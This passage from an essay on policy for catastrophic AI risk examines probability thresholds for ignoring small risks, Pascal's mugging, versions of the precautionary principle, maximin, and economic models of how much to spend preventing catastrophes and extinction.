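| 1 in a trillion | Peterson, who thinks nobody doubts that it is negligible | A risk over a whole lifetime |
| About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton, a contemporary philosopher | Any outcome about as unlikely as 50 tails in a row |

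Whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on the period it covers. A person who ignores a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of death is ignoring a chance of about 3.6 per cent a year.

It also matters whether the figure describes the danger to one person or the chance of an event. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 20 million of the world's 8 billion people, and everyone is equally exposed. A 1 in 2,500 chance of that catastrophe gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The smallest probability in the six-pathway example, 0.2 per cent over ten years, gives each person a five-in-a-million chance of dying, which is still above a one-in-a-million threshold for individuals.

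Some writers have tried to avoid choosing a number. One proposal is to ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But natural risks can be serious, as radon is, and a plague made with AI would add to the natural ones. A second proposal is to ignore harms that scientists could never detect. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue against this with an example from Hansson, in which three substances each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point, from 0, 1 and 10 per cent. Each substance kills five extra people in every thousand, but investigators can identify only the first one's victims, and they can't tell the third one's extra deaths from random variation.

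### How a large risk can disappear

If a thousand independent pathways to catastrophe each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next ten years, the chance of at least one happening is 4.9 per cent. A legislator who applies Buffon's threshold to each pathway ignores all thousand and concludes that there is no risk. If an adviser first sorts the pathways into a hundred groups of ten, each group has a chance of about 1 in 2,000, which is above the threshold. The legislator then counts every group and finds a total risk of 4.9 per cent, although only the grouping has changed.

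The same thing can happen to a single entry. A pathway with a 0.5 per cent chance over ten years passes Buffon's test, but if somebody lists it month by month, each of the 120 entries has a chance of 1 in 24,000 and fails. Kosonen calls this the Outcome Individuation Problem. Her example is extinction by asteroid, divided by the hour of impact, such as between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. Likewise, a driver who applied a one-in-a-million threshold to each car trip, instead of to a lifetime of driving, would never wear a seat belt. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues more broadly that views which dismiss small existential risks also tend to undermine the case for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

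Lundgren and Stefánsson present the problem as a dilemma. In their example, a new chemical gives each of 5 million people a one-in-a-million chance of death, and 5,000 towns of a thousand people each decide whether to allow it. The chance that anyone dies in a given town is about 1 in 1,000, so every council may reasonably call the risk trivial. Across all the towns, however, the chance that somebody dies is more than 99 per cent. Decision-makers who apply the threshold town by town can therefore end up ignoring a nearly certain death. To apply it to everyone, they would have to consider the whole population over time, together with all the other chemicals that regulators may later approve, and nobody can do that calculation. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the threshold does not belong in a theory of how people should choose.

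The second half of the dilemma is less of a problem for someone who has listed the pathways and added up their probabilities, because they can apply the threshold to the total for AI. Some of the problem remains, though, because AI is one technology among many. If every ministry dismissed its own small risk, the state would be in the same position as the 5,000 towns.

Their other objection applies to rules that ignore small risks completely. Suppose a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the rule treats the paints as equally good, which is plainly wrong. The same rule would let a company refuse a free safety measure against any risk below the threshold.

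### Attempts to repair the threshold

The simplest fix is to decide how much total risk one is willing to ignore and divide it by the number of entries on the list. Someone who accepts an error of 1 in 10,000 in the total can drop entries below 1 in 500,000 from a list of 50. With 120 entries, the limit falls to 1 in 1.2 million, so splitting a danger into monthly entries no longer removes it from the list. The thousand pathways also stay on the list, since none of them falls below the limit of 1 in 10 million for a list of that length.

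Philosophers have looked for a rule that would work for any choice, including choices between gains. Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake. Pruss (2022) accepts the idea in *How to discount small probabilities* but shows that it needs amending. He describes a game in which the player receives a randomly drawn whole number of dollars, from −1 up to some very large number. With 20,000 equally likely results, the game pays about $10,000 on average, and the player can lose at most a dollar. Yet a player who ignored everything below 1 in 10,000 would ignore every result, because each has a 1 in 20,000 chance.

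Kosonen examines a version called Tail Discounting, which avoids this. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and cuts off a fixed amount of probability at each end. Dividing an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change what is cut. Suppose the catastrophes on a list make up the worst 3 per cent of possible decades, and the threshold is 1 in 10,000. The rule removes 0.01 percentage points and leaves about 2.99 per cent. The discarded outcomes are still used to break ties, so the rule favours the safer paint.

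But Tail Discounting ignores the worst outcomes first. If extinction had a 1 in 20,000 chance and nothing could be worse, the rule would ignore it, even though extinction would account for 400,000 expected deaths, compared with 600,000 from the six catastrophes in the earlier example. Kosonen replies that some futures full of suffering may be worse than extinction and are not very improbable. Extinction would then lie nearer the middle of the ranking and still count. But whether the rule counts extinction would then depend on how likely such futures are, which few legislators would want to debate. She also shows that someone who follows the rule can make a series of trades, each acceptable under the rule, that together guarantee a loss. She concludes that discounting small probabilities has serious problems as a theory of rational choice.

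A threshold can also lead to bad decisions when people apply it to their own contribution. In another of Kosonen's cases, many asteroids are heading for Earth. Each is very unlikely to hit, but at least one probably will. There are many defence systems, each can aim at only one asteroid, and firing has a small downside. If every operator ignores tiny probabilities, nobody fires, and an asteroid almost certainly strikes. Kosonen proposes that people ask whether everyone together has a real chance of making a difference. Similarly, if a safety test lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in a million at each of a thousand AI companies, any one company could call its share negligible, but the test would lower the total by about 0.1 percentage points.

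Kosonen adds that it matters whether the small probabilities are independent. If a thousand people hear the same unbelievable story, the story is no more likely to be true than if one person hears it. Similarly, fifty pathways that all require the same one-in-a-trillion condition have a combined probability of at most one in a trillion.

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes ignoring possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. This may escape the problem of division, since an asteroid strike at two o'clock seems no more abnormal than one at some time that day. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, give three arguments against the theory, and Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Even if Smith is right, the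 theory would be hard to apply to AI, because people who disagree about AI also disagree about what would be normal for a technology with such a short history.

Others, including Aven and Seif, defend thresholds as useful for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* One could also lower the threshold when confidence in an estimate is low. Lundgren and Stefánsson considered this in their first paper and thought that the same problems would return at every level of confidence. It would also help a sceptic of AI risk very little, since hardly anybody has much confidence in these estimates, so the threshold would be low and few possible catastrophes could be dropped.

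### What happens without a threshold

The usual alternative is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. On this method no probability is too small to count, so even a very unlikely prize or threat can outweigh everything else if it is large enough.

The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom published in 2009. In Kosonen's version, a stranger tells Pascal that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and will give him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for ten livres. If Pascal gives this a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average, and he should pay. If he thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more. Finding bigger promises less believable helps Pascal only if the probability he assigns to them falls at least as fast as the promises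 grow.

Pascal could also say that the probability is zero, but someone who starts at zero and updates by the usual rules of probability can never move from it, whatever happens. Pascal ought to reconsider if the stranger then took him on a tour of the Seventh Dimension, but he would be unable to.

Kosonen retells a version of the story by Balfour that is closer to the debate about AI. A man in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says the brewery that makes a certain ale also develops vaccines, and needs another £2 to keep its electricity on. He says he has left his wallet at home, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. He adds that Pascal must spend the rest of his life working out which of his actions is least likely to destroy humanity.

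Fanaticism, as philosophers use the word, is the view that any chance of a prize, however tiny, is better than a certain good if the prize is large enough. The view is surprisingly hard to avoid. In the essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a devil visits somebody with a year to live and offers to swap that year for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten happy years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent. Each trade looks sensible. After ten of them the person has a 99 per cent chance of ten billion years, but after 50,000 the chance of surviving is less than one in 10²¹.

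Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities has at least one of three unwelcome consequences. It sometimes requires giving up a sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous, or it sometimes requires passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. So a threshold's odd results don't show that people should do without one.

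Narayanan and Kapoor apply this worry to AI policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the claim that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any finite loss. They criticize the view that extinction is almost infinitely bad because of all the future lives it would prevent.

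### Price's sliding bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks commentators on AI forget this principle, and he wrote the article partly in response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI does today.

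Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. For AI that could threaten the species, Price suggests commercial aviation's accident rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights.

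Nobody has said what corresponds to a flight in this comparison. One accident in 10 million releases of an AI model would be a very different standard from one in 10 million years. The principle is easier to make exact. Suppose people may ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100, which is an expected loss of 0.01 deaths. At the same expected loss, the threshold is 1 in 2 billion for a catastrophe that kills 20 million and 1 in 800 billion for one that kills everyone alive.

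In this form, the probability threshold keeps falling as the stakes rise, so if the stakes have no limit, we would have to buy the man in the pub his pint, however improbable his claim. Price recognizes this difficulty, but answers that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, and that Pascal's mugging isn't really relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The stakes are also limited if one counts only people now alive, as the aggregation argument can, because a catastrophe could kill at most about 8 billion of them.

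Price concludes that those who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden of proof, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on those who want to restrict freedom. These positions are compatible because Price is discussing when to take a danger seriously, and a government can investigate a risk thoroughly without yet having grounds to ban anything.

### Where a risk of 1 to 3 per cent falls

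A 1 per cent chance is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, which is the highest in the table, and 10 billion times a one-in-a-trillion chance. A 1 per cent chance of 20 million deaths amounts to 200,000 expected deaths. To produce the same expected loss, a one-in-a-trillion danger would have to kill 200 quadrillion people, or 25 million times the world's population. An argument for action at 1 per cent doesn't have to rely on an immense number of possible future lives, as an argument at one in a trillion does.

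It is therefore useful to check whether the case still holds when only people alive today are counted. At 1 in 1,000, which Kosonen gives as a very conservative estimate for an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, the expected loss is 8 million lives, and she thinks nobody should ignore it. At one in a million it is 8,000, enough to justify some cheap precautions but hardly a worldwide halt to AI. Anyone who demands a halt at that probability must also count future generations, and the Pascal objection then begins to apply. At one in a billion the expected loss is eight lives, and the argument depends almost entirely on the size of the imagined stakes.

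Estimates for a single danger can fall on both sides of these thresholds. Kosonen cites estimates of the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next hundred years that range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Non-specialists also find such numbers hard to interpret. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves optimists, but even 0.015 per cent is above Buffon's threshold.

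They object to a 1 per cent estimate because nobody has evidence for it, which is different from objecting that 1 per cent is too small to matter. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* connects the two objections by arguing that the quality of people's evidence sometimes gives them good reason to round very small probabilities down to zero. This is persuasive if the evidence can't distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, but much less so if it can't distinguish zero from 2 per cent, because rounding down would then discard a risk that may well be real.

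## Choosing a rule for weighing rare catastrophes

Reducing a risk may cost too much even when the risk is too large to ignore. Policymakers can use several rules to weigh a rare catastrophe against the cost of preventing it, and these rules sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same law.

| Rule | What it recommends | Where it fits best | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Act if the average benefit exceeds the cost | Analysts have reasonable estimates of the probabilities | A guess passes for a measurement |
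| Weak precautionary principle | Don't postpone action merely for lack of proof | Delay could be irreversible | It doesn't identify which action to take |
| Strong precautionary principle | Restrict an activity until its makers show that it is safe | The restriction carries no serious risk of its own | It forbids every option |
| Catastrophic-harm precautionary principle | Take precautions against the worst scenarios | Only one side of the choice could end in catastrophe | It doesn't settle how much to spend |
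| Maximin | Choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad | Nobody knows the probabilities, and taking the risk would gain little | It ignores likelihood and large benefits |

### Expected value

The expected value of a law is its average benefit over all possible futures. In the six-pathway example, suppose a country of 40 million people is considering a rule on AI. A catastrophe that killed 20 million people worldwide, with the same share of the population dying in every country, would kill 100,000 of this country's citizens. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure that American agencies use, the loss would be $1 trillion.

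The six probabilities add up to 3 per cent over ten years, so if the losses add, the expected loss is $30 billion. A rule that cuts each probability by a tenth is worth $3 billion. If the loss can happen only once, perhaps because the same people would die in whichever catastrophe came first, the expected loss depends instead on the probability of at least one catastrophe. That probability is between 1 and 3 per cent, so the rule is worth between $1 billion and $3 billion. If the rule costs $2 billion, whether its benefit exceeds its cost may depend entirely on how the catastrophes are correlated.

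The $10 million figure reflects what people will give up to avoid small risks, not a price at which anybody would agree to die. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The figure is harder to interpret for very large losses. Twenty million deaths would come to $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

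American regulators have relied on cost-benefit analysis since 1981, and a White House office reviews the analysis behind every significant regulation before approving it. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) points out that this method works when analysts can quantify the probability of harm with reasonable confidence, but that there is no consensus on what to do about a possible catastrophe when they can't.

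### When nobody knows the probabilities

In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately argued that risk differs from uncertainty. A roulette player faces a risk, because anyone can calculate the odds. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where people can describe the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could probably be persuaded to give a percentage chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on that number. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect put forecasts of extinction from AI in the same category.

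Many cases fall between the two. Analysts may be confident only that a probability lies between 1 and 10 per cent, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. Regulators can then use breakeven analysis. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it should go ahead, whatever the probabilities within that range.

The benefits of the $2 billion AI rule range from $1 billion to $3 billion, so they may not cover its cost. But legislators can still work out how effective the rule would have to be. With $1 trillion at stake, it breaks even if it lowers the chance of the loss by 0.2 percentage points, which is a fifteenth of the risk if the total is 3 per cent and a fifth if the total is 1 per cent. They can then ask engineers and public health officials whether a reduction of that size is believable.

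Sunstein considers the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely, essentially arbitrary. Under this principle, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe depends on how the possibilities are divided. Somebody who distinguishes only "catastrophe" from "no catastrophe" would put the risk at 50 per cent. If they listed six catastrophes and "none", they would put it at 86 per cent.

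Regulators can also wait for better evidence. The version of the official US guidance that applied until 2023 suggested waiting when data were lacking, but warned that delay also has costs. The same lack of data prevents regulators from calculating those costs.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, think the case for waiting is especially weak for AI. Many products rely on the same few general-purpose models, so one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once, and those failures can spread to other systems. By the time anybody understands the danger, it may be too late to stop it. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best early, when officials know least. The comparison is reasonable for harms that spread quickly, but early action based on poor information will often turn out to be unnecessary. Governments therefore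 need to be able to reverse it, and Kolt and colleagues want rules that change as evidence arrives.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

The weak precautionary principle, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) describe it in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, is roughly that governments should not use incomplete science as a reason to postpone preventive measures when an activity could do serious harm and delay could make the damage irreversible. They argue that this is already a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

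The principle is hard to dispute in this form, but it gives little support for so definite a duty. A government that may not use uncertainty as an excuse can still reject a measure that costs too much or wouldn't work. Druzin and colleagues also start from the claim that experts generally agree the risk is not zero. That is a very low standard, since there is also a non-zero chance that the man in the pub who asks Pascal for a pint is telling the truth.

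The strong principle is much stricter. As Sunstein (2003) describes it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, people who create a potential risk must prove that it is acceptable, and the state must regulate them even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

#### The paralysis objection

Sunstein rejects the strong principle because it "leads in no directions at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, and neither comes with proof of safety, so a consistent follower of the principle would have to forbid both. For example, a ban on powerful AI models might prevent an engineered plague but might also prevent somebody from finding a treatment for a natural one.

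The objection applies directly to a total of 1 to 3 per cent. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Sunstein expects paralysis if governments prohibit everything with a 1 per cent chance of significant harm, because the ban would cover so many courses of action, possibly including doing nothing. Someone who wants to regulate AI because its risk exceeds 1 per cent therefore has to explain why the same threshold doesn't rule out the regulation.

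Many people find the principle helpful even if it forbids everything, which Sunstein (2003) explains partly by bias. People notice dangers that easily come to mind, pay too little attention to how likely they are, and overlook the wider effects of regulating them. A supporter of AI rules who has read a vivid account of a plague may not think about the treatments that a rule could delay. The same bias can also lead people to oppose rules, since a patient waiting for a treatment can easily imagine losing it.

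One reply is that the objection applies only to the strong principle, because the weak one doesn't forbid anything and so can't cause paralysis. Another is to limit the principle to catastrophes. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, supports precautions against worst-case scenarios for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later, and governments sometimes face uncertainty rather than measurable risk. The first two are reasons to apply expected value properly, so only the third calls for a different rule.

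Sunstein also grants much of what the aggregation argument depends on. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he accepts that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, even if the probability is fairly low "in individual cases or even in the aggregate". He compares this to buying insurance. He criticizes people who treat only one side of a decision as dangerous.

Limiting the principle to catastrophes works well when only one option could plausibly lead to catastrophe. For example, requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA may inconvenience some laboratories, but it is hard to see how it could kill millions. Opponents of a worldwide halt to AI, however, can describe disasters that a halt might cause or fail to prevent, and then even the narrower principle can't settle whether to halt.

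#### One decision or all of them

Vredenburgh, a philosopher replying to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, raises a problem closer to the aggregation argument. The precautionary principle applies only when serious harm is likely enough, but it doesn't specify which decisions to consider together. It probably permits the release of one slightly better AI system, which adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, but calls for caution about the full series of releases. A government that applies the principle to each release separately could therefore accept a large total risk, as the 5,000 towns did when each approved a trivial one.

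Vredenburgh sees no neutral way to choose the scope, and expects politicians to choose a narrow one, given how they have handled climate change. But legislatures do seem to have a reason to choose the broad one. A statute applies to every model that meets its definition, so legislators are already deciding about the series, whereas a company decides about its own next model. Choosing the broad scope doesn't settle how much risk is too much, and Vredenburgh is probably right that any threshold will be vague.

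### Maximin

Maximin requires a decision-maker to compare only the worst outcome of each option. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, gives an example in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A decision-maker following maximin would choose B. If the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, A might be the better choice, but in the example nobody knows the chances.

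Gardiner doesn't recommend maximin for every decision. He takes three conditions from John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice:

1. The decision-maker can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
2. The decision-maker cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that policy isn't based on far-fetched claims. When all these conditions are met, he thinks precaution is reasonable and running the risk looks foolhardy.

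The third condition clearly holds for AI catastrophes, and many people would say that the first does too. Whether the second holds depends on the law under debate. It roughly holds for a screening rule, because a laboratory that waits an extra day for its DNA loses very little. It fails for a halt to AI if powerful systems would cure common diseases, because patients care a great deal about that gain. Sunstein sees serious problems with maximin when avoiding the worst case would be very costly, would give up large benefits or "miracles", or would create uncertain risks of its own.

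Tokson nevertheless calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs a maximin strategy. He argues that if regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, it is better than waiting until somebody can measure the costs and benefits.

But maximin doesn't support that conclusion. Basic safety requirements like those in SB 1047 would make a catastrophe less likely but wouldn't rule it out. The worst outcome is the same with or without the law, so someone who considers only worst outcomes has no reason to prefer the law. Maximin would favour a measure that removed the worst outcome, such as a ban that nobody could evade, but Tokson is defending something far more modest. He needs a rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight but still accounts for their probability, as Kolt proposed for cost-benefit analysis.

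Maximin also fits badly with the aggregation argument. Anyone who can add up the probabilities doesn't meet Rawls's first condition for using maximin. And because maximin ignores probabilities, one terrible possibility is enough, so a long list adds nothing. A supporter of regulation may turn to maximin after losing confidence in the estimates, but that is a new argument and has to satisfy Rawls's other two conditions.

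Tokson allows that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers think the benefits it would impede probably outweigh the harms. This is sensible, but it brings back a rough version of expected value. In an earlier article, *Maximin*, Sunstein concludes that maximin is generally a bad rule for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. One exception he gives is when the worst case is very bad and not improbable. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then recommend the same precaution, so maximin adds little.

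### Fat tails and ruin

According to two other arguments, expected value breaks down for the worst outcomes. The economist Martin Weitzman made one of them about climate change in 2009. It concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average. A short historical record can't show how bad the extremes are, and accounting for that uncertainty tends to make the tail fatter.

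His "dismal theorem" combines this with the standard economic assumption that people suffer more from losing a dollar when they are poor. In the usual formula, the suffering grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the probability of near-total ruin shrinks more slowly than the suffering grows, the expected loss is infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk slightly.

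The formulas in *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) show how abruptly this can happen. They describe the size of a catastrophe with a number β, where a lower β means larger losses. On the higher of the paper's two settings for risk aversion, a catastrophe multiplies the measure of hardship by β/(β − 3) on average. When β is 4, the average catastrophe destroys 20 per cent of consumption and the multiplier is 4. When β is 3.1, the loss is about 24 per cent and the multiplier is 31. When β is 3, the loss is 25 per cent and the multiplier is infinite. Martin and Pindyck have to exclude tails this fat (β of 3 or less) for their model to work.

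Critics such as William Nordhaus answered that the infinite expected loss comes from the formula. No real loss is infinitely bad, and any limit on losses makes the expected loss finite. If the worst AI could do is kill everyone alive, and each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome is an expected loss of $80 billion. The critics seem right about the infinity, but a milder form of Weitzman's warning still holds, because the expected loss depends heavily on the chosen limit and on the shape of a tail that nobody can measure.

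In 2014, Nassim Taleb and colleagues based an argument for precaution on the risk of ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Their main example was genetically modified crops. The reasoning can be illustrated by a bet that adds 10 per cent to everything a gambler owns 99 times out of 100, and loses him everything the other time. The average gain is 8.9 per cent, so a gambler who maximises expected value would take the bet every time. After 100 bets he has a 37 per cent chance of still owning anything, and after 500 less than 1 per cent. Taleb and colleagues conclude that no ordinary benefit can justify repeated exposure to ruin on a global scale. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, they add that a prediction of no harm from existing models isn't enough, because the models may leave out the variables that matter.

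This is a good reason not to treat extinction as just a very large accident. It gives less support to the aggregation argument, because a catastrophe that kills 20 million people is not ruin in this sense. The gambler also faces the same odds each time, whereas the danger from AI may be concentrated in one transition. And he can remove his risk of ruin by quitting, but humanity would still face natural pandemics and asteroids without AI. If AI would help against those, giving it up is also risky.

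### Why several good projects can be too many

Martin and Pindyck prove that when the costs are large, preventing every one of several catastrophes can be a mistake, even if preventing each one alone would be worth the cost.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will happen at a future date unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both now and at that date. If the other catastrophe were still going to happen, people would pay up to 40 per cent to prevent one, so each project is worth its cost on its own. But they would pay only 60 per cent to prevent both, which is less than twice 40. Paying for the first project makes them much poorer, so a second payment hurts more. Preventing both is better than preventing neither, but preventing exactly one is best.

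The general result is that benefits add while costs multiply. Let w be the largest share of consumption people would give up permanently to prevent a catastrophe, and τ the share it would actually cost. A number η, which is greater than 1, measures how much more a loss hurts when people are poor. Then define:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

B is the benefit in terms of welfare and K is the cost. The best set of projects is the one that makes this ratio as large as possible:

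(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

If the costs and benefits are all small and there are few projects, society can use the ordinary test of whether each project's benefit exceeds its cost. Otherwise, it has to compare every possible combination of projects, and there are 64 for six projects. Starting with the best single project and adding others can miss the best combination. In one example with three catastrophes, the first is the best to prevent if society can prevent only one, but the best policy is to prevent only the second and third.

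Martin and Pindyck illustrate the result with rough estimates for seven catastrophes, which do not include AI. The table gives costs and benefits as permanent shares of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Cost | Benefit if η = 2 | Prevent it? | Benefit if η = 4 | Prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
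| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

The benefit exceeds the cost in every row, yet society should leave two of the catastrophes alone in one case and three in the other. Changing η alone reverses the conclusion for climate, bioterrorism and storms. The paper describes some of these numbers as speculative, and the model assumes that the catastrophes are independent and recur at a constant rate.

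#### Many small catastrophes

The result also holds for small catastrophes if there are enough of them. If preventing each one is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent, society should prevent only about 17 of them when η is 2, nine when it is 3 and six when it is 4, however long the list. Many small projects can even crowd out a large one that would be worth doing by itself.

A critic of the aggregation argument could use this limit against a long programme of AI rules that each look worthwhile, but few proposed rules would cost anywhere near 1.5 per cent of consumption, which is about $840 a year for every American. If both figures were a hundred times smaller, each rule would cost about $8 a year per American, and the same formula would allow nearly 1,700 rules when η is 2. The limit therefore matters for measures that would slow the whole economy, such as a long halt to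 AI, but hardly at all for DNA screening.

In other respects the paper supports the aggregation argument. Preventing a catastrophe is worth more when there are other dangers, because another loss does more harm to people who may also lose a great deal elsewhere. In the example with two catastrophes, people would pay 40 per cent to prevent one of them, compared with 33 per cent if it were the only threat. The paper also favours partial measures, since halving the chance of a catastrophe is worth more than half as much as eliminating that chance.

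A measure that works against several catastrophes counts as one project, with one cost and the combined benefit. Martin and Pindyck give the example of a policy that prevents both nuclear and biological terrorism. For AI, better security at the leading companies might make it harder both for terrorists to steal a model and for a model to escape. If so, an analysis should count the cost of that security once and include both benefits.

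### How much to spend on extinction risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies expected value to the extreme end of the list. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a death rate of about 0.3 per cent, though he doubts this was the ideal amount.

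Being willing to pay that much makes sense only if the money buys safety, so his rough formula has three factors:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

To estimate effectiveness, he assumes that spending 1 per cent more would lower the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its level. He takes the risk to be 1 per cent and the value of a life to be 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

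The full model allows for diminishing returns. Its main case assumes a single 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years and gives no weight to future generations. Half of the risk cannot be removed, and spending a year's output would remove half of the rest. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output each year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Halving the initial risk lowers the best spending rate to 8.3 per cent, while giving modest weight to future people instead raises it to 29.5 per cent.

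He then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including extinction risks anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output a year, and it was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs. But in 33.1 per cent of them it was zero, because the risk was too low or the spending too ineffective. In the main case, the best amount would fall to zero if the risk were 0.1 per cent.

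These numbers depend heavily on the assumption about effectiveness, for which there is almost no evidence. Lashkari (2023), commenting on an early version in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, sees huge uncertainty in the inputs but praises Jones for a simple, transparent analysis of a question that economists had not explored. Jones himself says in an interview with Gilson (2026) that he can't give the exact right number. He also chose the range of 0 to 2 per cent himself, so anyone who thinks the true risk is one in a million can't rely on the average of 8.1 per cent.

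Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion about nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on catastrophic risk. They prefer this argument to an appeal to all future generations, because democratic governments can't use an appeal that would also demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

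Jones writes about spending, such as money for safety research, not restrictions on AI. He leaves the choice of policy open, though he mentions a tax on AI chips to pay for research. The high value of life can also count in AI's favour. Jones reports finding in an earlier paper that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI would greatly reduce deaths from other causes.

Jones's figures don't apply to a list of catastrophes that humanity would survive. The six in the running example would cause 600,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people, which gives each person a 0.0075 per cent chance of dying. At $10 million a life, removing that risk is worth $750 a person over the ten years. His main case supports spending about $13,400 per American every year. Adding a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction to the list would raise the $750 to about $10,750, and that one disputed entry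 would account for more than nine-tenths of the total.

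## Asking whether the state may restrict people for the risks they create

A law whose benefits exceed its costs can still wrong the people it restricts. A duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA might save many lives at modest cost, but it would bind thousands of sellers and laboratories that have never hurt anybody and probably never will. Many libertarians think that no benefit to others, however large, can justify this. They believe the state may use force only against people who violate somebody's rights, so they need to know whether creating a risk violates anybody's rights.

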